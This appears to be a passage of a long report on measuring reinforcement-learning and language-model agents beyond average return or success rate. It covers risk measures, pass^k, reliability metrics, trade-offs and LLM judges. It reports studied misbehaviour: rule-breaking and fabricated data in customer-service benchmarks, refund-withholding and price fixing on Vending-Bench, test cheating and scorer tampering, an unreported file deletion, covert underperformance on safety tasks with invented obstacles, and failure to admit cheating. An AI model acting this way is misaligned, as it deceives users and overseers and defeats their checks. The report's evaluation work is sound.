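The predictions may be wrong as well. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi et al., 2019) proves that many useful statistics, including percentiles, can't be learned exactly by the usual method of working backwards from each situation to the one before it. Suppose an action leads to situation X 40% of the time and to Y 60% of the time. X always returns 0, and Y has a median return of 100. If Y always returns 100, the action's median return is also 100. But if Y returns 100 only 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, the action returns 100 only 36% of the time, so its median is 0. The medians of X and Y are the same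 in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out the action's median. Means don't have this problem, because the action's mean return depends only on the mean returns of X and Y and how likely each is.

In a small test environment, Rowland and colleagues found that one established method overestimated the variance of returns. A simple new method underestimated it, and its predicted variance shrank to zero, as if the returns were perfectly consistent.

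*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) studies another distribution, the returns a policy could get after one more training update, depending on which random sample of data the update uses. On a simulated walking robot, the standard deviation of these returns was 799 with ordinary PPO and 1,246 when PPO also learned a return distribution. Adding a penalty for predicted distributions with extreme tails reduced it to 196.

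### When no risk measure is needed

Sometimes one policy is better whatever the user thinks about risk. Policy X has first-order stochastic dominance over policy Y if, for every number z,

P(return of X ≤ z) ≤ P(return of Y ≤ z)

In other words, X is never more likely than Y to end up at or below any given score. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the classical result that this holds exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for everyone who never prefers a lower return to a higher one, whether they avoid risk or seek it.

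A robot that makes a perfect breakfast on 90% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 10% dominates policy A. A robot that always scores 90 also has a higher mean than A but doesn't dominate it, because a user who cares only about breakfasts that score above 95 would choose A, which makes one on 85% of mornings.

If two policies have the same mean but different distributions, neither dominates the other. Ramasubramanian and colleagues explain that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under a curve showing the probability of exceeding each possible reward. This also holds for breakfast scores between 0 and 100. If two different curves have the same area under them, each must be higher than the other somewhere. Policy B's curve stays at 100% up to a score of 85, then drops to 0. Policy A's stays at 85% up to a score of 100. Both areas are 85, and the curves cross at a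 score of 85.

The choice between A and B therefore depends on one's attitude to risk. Anyone who is even slightly risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, will choose B.

Plotting these curves before choosing a risk measure is a useful precaution. It would have prevented the mistake with Majumdar and Pavone's two controllers by showing that the one with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dominates the other. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles apply the same idea to training runs instead of episodes.

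### Should the reward already include risk?

A defender of expected return could argue that these measures would be unnecessary if return measured exactly what the user values. The user would then be indifferent between A and B, so preferring B shows only that the scores of 0, 85 and 100 aren't the user's utilities.

The designer can correct them. If burnt eggs scored −100, A's average would fall to 70 and B would win. Alternatively, the utility of a breakfast could be the square root of its score, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before:

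A: 0.85 × √100 + 0.15 × √0 = 8.5

B: √85 ≈ 9.2

B now has the higher average. Under this utility, A is worth as much as a breakfast that always scores 72.25, since √72.25 = 8.5.

This works well when an episode has one score at the end, but it is harder when rewards arrive step by step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot in general replace one Markov reward with another whose return is a curved function of the first reward's return, such as its square root. The only changes that keep all conceivable trajectories in the same order are multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant.

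If utility is the square root of total points, going from 0 to 10 points adds about 3.2 to the utility, while going from 90 to 100 adds only about 0.5. The right reward for a step therefore depends on how much the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward can't depend on that. Giving the agent a running total solves this, as it did for goals that combine several rewards. A Markov reward may also be enough in an environment where many conceivable trajectories can't happen, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

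A reward also reflects only one person's attitude to risk, but readers of a published result differ in theirs. To apply their own utility functions, they need to know how often A scores 100 and how often it scores 0, not just its mean of 85. The argument that utility already covers risk therefore supports publishing the distribution.

It also exposes a weakness of CVaR. Suppose a delivery company accepts a route only if the worst two-thirds of its results average at least 0. On route X, the robot always earns 0. On route Y, it loses 12 points one time in three and earns 12 otherwise, so the worst two-thirds average (−12 + 12)/2 = 0. Both routes are acceptable. If a coin flip decides which route the robot takes, the six equally likely results are −12, 0, 0, 0, 12 and 12, and the worst four average −3. The company would reject this plan before the flip, although it would accept either route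 afterwards.

Expected utility never produces this reversal, because the expected utility of a coin flip always lies between the utilities of its two outcomes. Anyone who finds the reversal unreasonable can still use CVaR to describe how bad the worst episodes are, but should choose between policies by expected utility. Majumdar and Pavone, who discuss a similar reversal, propose applying the risk measure again at every step instead of once to the total. This makes the judgements consistent over time, but they acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret.

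## What does a success rate leave out when the agent is a language model?

When a language-model agent earns 0 or 1 per attempt, its success rate determines its whole return distribution. If it succeeds 80% of the time, 80% of its returns are 1 and the rest are 0. The success rate therefore also determines the standard deviation, median and CVaR, so the measures that separated the two breakfast robots add no information. To learn more, a tester has to look at how the agent achieved each success and which tasks it passes repeatedly.

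### A correct booking and a broken rule

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent chats with a simulated customer, played by another language model, and can look up and change records in a database. It also gets a written policy with rules on matters such as refunds and authorization. In the airline tasks it books, changes and cancels flights, and in the retail tasks it handles orders, returns and exchanges. Whether an attempt passes depends mainly on the result, such as the final state of the database.

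An attempt can count as a success even if the agent broke the rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a customer volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking correctly but skips the required identity check. The customer was the account holder, so this did no harm. But a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking too.

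Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success: the agent completes the task but breaks a binding rule or misinforms the user on the way. They evaluate agents on four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own test.
- Efficiency is what the attempt cost in time, text processed and tool calls.
- Interaction quality is how well the agent served the customer.
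- Procedural integrity is whether it followed the policy and gave a true account of the data and its own actions.

Six yes-or-no checks from the last two axes serve as gates. Did every action comply with the policy? Did the agent describe the policy correctly? Did it do what it claimed to have done? Did the prices, dates and other data it reported match the records? Did it respect the customer's stated wishes, and did it answer every direct question? The gated score multiplies the benchmark's result U by the six answers:

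U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on every task. The table shows each model's success rate and its pass^4, the share of tasks it passed on all four attempts.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
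| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Counting corrupt successes as failures changes one ranking. Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points on retail tasks before this change and trails by 11 points after it. GPT-5 stays first in both domains.

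Mistral loses most because it often made things up. On the airline tasks, the data it gave customers matched the records in only 45% of attempts, and it invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. Its other results showed little sign of this, as it was the fastest of the three models and answered the customer's direct questions in 98% to 99% of attempts.

A false statement can matter even if the database is correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, and a check of the database would have found nothing wrong with it. But the airline refused to pay the discount, and a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's advice and awarded damages.

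### Who checks the checker?

GPT-5 judged all six gates by reading the transcripts, including its own. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its judgements and confirmed 134, or 89%. They also read all 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them for each model. GPT-5's flags were therefore about as accurate for its own transcripts as for those of other models.

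But these checks started from violations GPT-5 had reported, so they can't show how many it overlooked. If it was more lenient towards its own transcripts, its true corrupt share is above 27%.

The benchmark has faults too. Cao and colleagues found tasks that leave out legitimate solutions and checks that contradict each other. In some conversations, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent never carried it out and passed by accident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Cao and colleagues seem to have used all 50, since GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes are 16% of 200 attempts. Errors in the expected answers could distort both the success rates and the verdicts of the judge, which saw those answers.

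The gates also reduce the score to 0 for any violation, whether it's an unauthorised refund or a slightly wrong description of a baggage rule, so a corrupt share of 27% doesn't mean that 27% of successes did real damage. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, the judge's known errors are far too few to explain the gaps in the table. If 10% of the violations it flagged for GPT-5 were wrong, the corrupt share would fall from 27% to about 24%.

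### Money from unpaid refunds

A score in dollars can hide the same behaviour. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and answers emails, and its score is the money it has at the end. Like the trading returns in *LiveOption*, this return is easy to understand.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the highest balance so far. Along the way, the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also promised suppliers exclusive deals to get lower prices while buying from others. In a version with several competing agents, it organised price fixing.

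Each of these tactics can raise the final balance, as can choosing better stock, and the balance doesn't show which the agent used. The instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and the customers were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would treat real customers. But they show clearly that the score would not reveal how the model treated them.

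### Passing without doing the work

The agents in τ-bench usually did the job but broke rules while doing it. An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the job, as the boat in CoastRunners did when it collected points instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their programs or interfere with the tests.

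Cheating can greatly inflate a success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every transcript audited for cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not real solutions. For some models, cheating inflated the pass rate as much as fivefold.

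Kouremetis also told the agents not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated on some tasks they passed. Four models cheated more under some instructions than without them. But each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so a few chance results could account for some of those increases.

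The security company Gray Swan launched the best-known comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its cheating test uses ordinary tasks and covers 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A check that measured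 only free space would count this as a success.

These rates are also averages across scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A score of 62.8% could come from a model that always cheats in nearly 16 scenarios and never in the other nine, or from one that cheats in about five runs out of eight in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the nine scenarios without cheating would want to know which kind of model it had. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps distinguish the two.

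The scenarios ran in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so small differences between models are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That is too wide to rank it against close neighbours, but narrow enough to separate it from Grok 4.7. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

### A cheating rate also depends on the test

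Other tests give very different rates. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. These figures don't contradict Gray Swan's or Kouremetis's, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

Changing the test environment alone can change how often a model cheats. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. On harder versions of the tasks, models that had almost never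 cheated did so more often. A low cheating rate on easy tasks may therefore only mean that the model could solve them honestly.

Other agents' behaviour also affects how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for a team.

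Testers also have to find the cheating before they can count it, and they can't rely on asking the agent. AISI, the British institute behind the tests with 475 runs, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

NIST, the US standards agency, searched transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. The human check guards against false accusations, but NIST warns that the search may have missed cases.

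A third method is to plant opportunities to cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built shortcuts into command-line tasks so that a program can check whether an agent took one, without a person or a language model judging the transcript. Agents may also cheat in other ways, which this method would miss.

### Always on 80% of tasks, or 80% of the time on every task

Even if every success is genuine, a success rate doesn't show whether the agent can repeat its successes. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 80%.

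Two measures based on k attempts separate them. If p is the chance that the agent solves a given task in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

The first is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all of them do. Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)². It comes from the variance of a 0-or-1 result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

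1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

so the consistency of a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if its result is a coin flip.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent looks nearly perfect by pass@4 and poor by pass^4. Which measure matters depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can reliably test each result and try again should choose the erratic agent, because it will almost certainly solve any task within four attempts. An airline that uses it to answer refund requests can't do that. If the agent approves the same request on only three attempts out of five, customers with identical claims get different answers.

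If each agent has only one attempt at each task, the two will fail equally often. The steady agent still has an advantage, because it fails the same tasks every time. Once the airline knows which requests those are, it can send them to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-5 passed 58% of tasks on all four attempts (pass^4) and 92% at least once (pass@4). It passed 34% only some of the time and never passed the remaining 8%. Its overall success rate was 79%. If it had had that same chance on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 39% and its pass@4 nearly 100%.

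The gates make GPT-5 look much more erratic. In four attempts at each retail task, it completed 87% of the tasks without a violation at least once, but only 24% all four times. It could therefore handle most of these requests properly, and when it committed a violation on a task, it usually avoided one on another attempt.

Outcome consistency means little without the success rate. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1, and one that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0.

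The score also comes out too high when there are few attempts, because an agent may pass or fail all of them by luck and look perfectly consistent. With five attempts per task, the erratic agent's expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and a coin-flipping agent's is 0.2 instead of 0. Testers can remove this bias by multiplying each task's estimated variance by 5/4 before calculating the score.

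### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability in Rabanser and colleagues' framework. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and derived 12 metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar mix of actions, similar order of actions and similar costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when the instructions use different words, each relative to normal accuracy |
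| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations that occur |

After each task, the agent estimates how likely it is to have succeeded, and the three predictability metrics use that estimate. Calibration compares the average stated confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result.

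The steady and erratic agents show why calibration alone is not enough. If they say "80%" after every task, both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.84, but a user can't tell which results to check. The steady agent could raise its Brier score to 1 by saying 100% on the tasks it solves and 0% on the others. The erratic agent could improve its score only if it noticed its own mistakes.

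Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 error-free airline tasks from τ-bench and at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In further runs, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the data formats or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

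Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-web tasks offer more ways to fail.

Newer models broke fewer rules and were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability of a model's confidence to separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

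Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but several became less accurate when the same request was reworded.

The small overall gain is partly due to how the score is calculated. The score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and robustness is itself an average of three metrics. Two of those, for tool failures and format changes, make up two-ninths of the overall score and had almost no room to improve because they were already close to their maximum. Outcome consistency can also fall when a model begins to solve tasks it used to fail every time. Another part of the score rewards taking the same actions in the same order, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to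 a user who only wants a correct answer.

The low consistency and weak discrimination don't depend on that averaging, so they are better evidence of a problem than the overall trend. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. But they tested the agents on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released the GPT-6.2 models and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not describe current agents.

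### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could earn a high average, and good results for consistency or robustness would hide the problem further. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, like the cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning.

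Their separate safety score doesn't fully solve this, because it is also an average:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation)

The score weights violations by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The first may have deleted a customer's records, while the second made small mistakes that somebody can correct. The violation rate and severity distinguish these agents, so readers need both.

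On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. High-severity violations were rare, but with 26 tasks and five runs each, a model had only 130 attempts. If something happens in 1% of attempts, there is a 27% chance of not seeing it at all in 130. (A language model judged these violations as well, with the same risk of missed cases as in Cao and colleagues' study.)

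### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, so accuracy alone doesn't measure reliability. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, since an agent that solves every task every time is consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

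The objection gets stronger as success rates rise, because a high success rate leaves little room for erratic behaviour. For a given success rate, pass^4 is lowest when the agent has the same chance on every task:

| Success rate | Lowest possible pass^4 | Highest possible pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Two agents with the same 80% success rate can differ by 39 points in pass^4, but at 99% they can differ by at most 3. Measuring pass^4 therefore adds little on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved.

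This argument covers only repeated attempts at the same tasks under the same conditions. A 99% success rate with one wording of the instructions doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy with another. A high success rate also doesn't limit how many of the successes are corrupt, since an agent could complete every task and break a rule each time. A more capable model may follow rules better, as the newer models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests did, but evaluators have to measure that separately.

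### The same work under a different description

An average over tasks can also hide differences between users. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent with simulated customers of different personalities, including a confrontational one and a polite but easily distracted one. On the same task, the pass rate was 50% with some customers and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations, so this gap could easily be chance, but it illustrates how an acceptable average could conceal poor service for one group of customers.

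In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a better-supported difference. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting that its work was worse.

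If half the items came with each description, GPT-6 Astra's pooled success rate would be 13%, the same as that of a model that completed 13% under both. That model's failures would suggest that the tasks were hard, while GPT-6 Astra's gap between the two descriptions shows that it could have completed more of the safety work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so a tester who checked only that model would have had no reason to expect one.

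The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A success rate would record both an open refusal and a secretly poor attempt as 0, although the user learns that the work still needs doing only from the refusal.

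## What is given up when one number is replaced by many?

Outcome statistics, tail averages and reviews of how an agent succeeded can reveal things that a return doesn't show. But several numbers often don't determine which of two agents is better, and each number needs its own data before anyone should rely on it.

### Three agents and no ranking

Imagine three customer-service agents, each tested on 1,000 requests. A harmful action might be a refund to the wrong person.

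| Agent | Requests completed | Harmful actions | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 20 | $400 |
| B | 840 | 5 | $900 |
| C | 800 | 8 | $300 |

By completed requests alone, the agents rank A, B, C. If harmful actions count too, A no longer clearly leads, because it causes the most harm. B still beats C, since it completes more requests and does less harm. If cost also counts, B no longer clearly beats C, because C costs a third as much. With all three statistics, no agent is clearly better than any other.

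An agent Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every statistic and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates, and all three agents here are on it.

Dominance becomes rarer as statistics are added. If k statistics were unrelated and had no ties, one of two agents would dominate the other with probability 2 × (½)^k. That is 25% for three statistics and about one in 2,000 for twelve. Real statistics usually overlap, so dominance is more common than this, but it can still be rare.

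Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested eight commercial models on 305 long jobs on a desktop computer. The share of jobs completed puts all 28 pairs of models in order. If the number of steps and the cost per job count as well, only one pair stays in order: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna dominates Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most jobs, 77.7%, at $5.60 each, while GPT-5.6-Luna completed 74.4% at $0.51 each. (The first ranking was weaker than it looked, since 305 jobs leave a margin of error of almost 5 points on each share.)

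A frontier still helps a buyer by eliminating the dominated agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares agents on nine benchmarks and plots frontiers of accuracy against cost. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The buyer has to decide whether three more percentage points are worth about five times the price.

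### Three rules, three winners

One way to make that decision is to give everything a price. Suppose a completed request is worth $5 and a harmful action costs $20. Each agent's score is then

5 × (requests completed) − 20 × (harmful actions) − running cost

and A wins. The result depends heavily on the price of harm:

| Price of one harmful action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3,700 | $3,200 | $3,540 |
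| $50 | $3,100 | $3,050 | $3,300 |
| $200 | $100 | $2,300 | $2,100 |

A scores highest if a wrong refund is priced below about $33, C if the price is between $33 and $133, and B if it is higher. Using weights means accepting that enough good work can make up for any harm. At $20, for example, four completed requests offset one wrong refund.

A second way is to set thresholds, or gates. Suppose the company accepts at most 10 harmful actions and a running cost of at most $500, then picks the remaining agent that completes the most requests. A fails the first gate and B the second, so C wins. An agent that exceeds a limit is rejected however many requests it completes. Within the limit, though, the amount of harm doesn't affect the choice, so C could take two more harmful actions and still win. Gates can also leave several agents to choose between, or none.

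The third way is strict priority, where the company compares harmful actions first and uses the other statistics only to break ties. B wins with five harmful actions. This rule assumes that any reduction in harm is worth any loss of performance. An agent that refused every request would take no harmful actions and beat all three agents, so a company using this rule would also need to set a minimum number of completed requests.

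Weights seem most suitable for things that already have prices, such as computing costs and delays. A gate is usually easier to defend for irreversible harm, as with the cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning. Rabanser and colleagues, who also keep safety out of their average, recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

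Gates and strict priority depend on small counts, which vary by chance. If C's true rate is 8 harmful actions per 1,000 requests, it will still exceed the limit of 10 in about 18% of tests. If B's true rate is 5, C will appear less harmful than B in about one test in six.

### How many episodes show that something is rare?

An agent with no observed failures may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

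(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 episodes without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs about 470 episodes in total to rule out 1%.

This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If all 130 attempts were independent, having no failures would rule out failure rates above 2.3%. If an agent always behaved the same way on the same task, there would be only 26 independent results, and the bound would be closer to 11%. Either bound would apply only to requests like the ones tested.

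Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 300 episodes cost about $550 and 3,000 cost about $5,500, which most companies can afford. Testing alone is impractical when failures must be much rarer. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

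Tail averages also use data inefficiently. In a test of 100 episodes, the average of the worst 10% rests on only ten. Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 in 5% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, so its true worst-10% average is 50. A 100-episode test will usually include between 1 and 10 costly episodes, which gives a measured average between 10 and 100. About 12% of such tests would put this agent within a budget of 25. Averaging over 100 bad episodes would take 1,000 episodes in total for the worst 10% and 10,000 for the worst 1%.

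### Twelve chances to find a difference

The more statistics a tester compares, the more likely it is that one of them will differ by chance. A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty when there is no real difference. With twelve independent statistics, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

and with twenty it is 64%.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Jordan and colleagues (2024) divided by 112, one for each pairing of eight algorithms and 14 tasks. The correction widens the confidence intervals. With twelve statistics, keeping each interval as narrow as before takes a little more than twice as many episodes.

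Testers can avoid much of this loss by naming one main statistic before the test. They apply the full 5% significance threshold to that statistic and treat surprises in the others as ideas to check on new episodes. This also prevents a team from measuring twelve statistics and later calling the most favorable one its main result.

A fixed list can't include a harm nobody has thought of. Breaking results down by group can also be the most important part of an evaluation, even when it looks like fishing for differences. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) describes a system that identified people's gender from photographs with 90% accuracy but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The article recommends choosing the important groups in advance where possible, correcting for multiple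 comparisons and including many varied test cases. Many cases are needed because each group contains only a fraction of them. If a tester splits 1,000 episodes into 20 equal groups, a group with no observed failures may still have a true failure rate of 6%.

### What it costs to read the transcripts

Some statistics require someone to read what the agent did. For *OSWorld-Pro*, human annotators labelled every step of 305 trajectories, which averaged 55 steps. Each trajectory took 5 to 20 hours to label, and the whole set took more than 5,000 hours. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the same trajectories for about $250, or 82 cents each.

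The model agreed with the human labels in 94.1% of cases on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu option didn't exist. Humans judged the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of steps, but the model in only 5.1%. It also often disagreed with humans about whether a step had made any progress.

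Older judges were less reliable even at judging whether an agent had succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. When the best judge called an attempt successful, it was right about 70% of the time. One judge also looked for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct. When two human experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed on success 89% of the time. When the benchmarks' own fixed rules marked an attempt as successful, they were right 84% of the time, but they detected only 56% of the successes.

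Even a good judge gives many false warnings when the problem is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean episodes. If 100 of 10,000 episodes contain a violation, it flags 90 of those and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are correct.

Judges also miss violations, and more information doesn't always help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge with the full transcript missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that programmed checks and a language model had together caught. It missed the same 12 when it also received the server's logs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell real successes from attempts that only looked successful. The best setup, given one of each, ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions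 as evidence that the agent had finished.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't reliably correct its mistakes, because voting can't remove a mistake that appears in every answer, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) points out. Narrow questions seem to work better. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the judge checked a list of specific criteria for each task and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of them. The results from *Claw-Eval* suggest using a program where one can check the rule, such as whether a refund exceeded the limit.

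Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour agents from their own model family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt accepted 37.5% of failed attempts by agents from its own family, compared with 10.7% of other agents' failures. But the six judging methods as a whole showed no clear bias of this kind, and another judge was relatively stricter with its own family.

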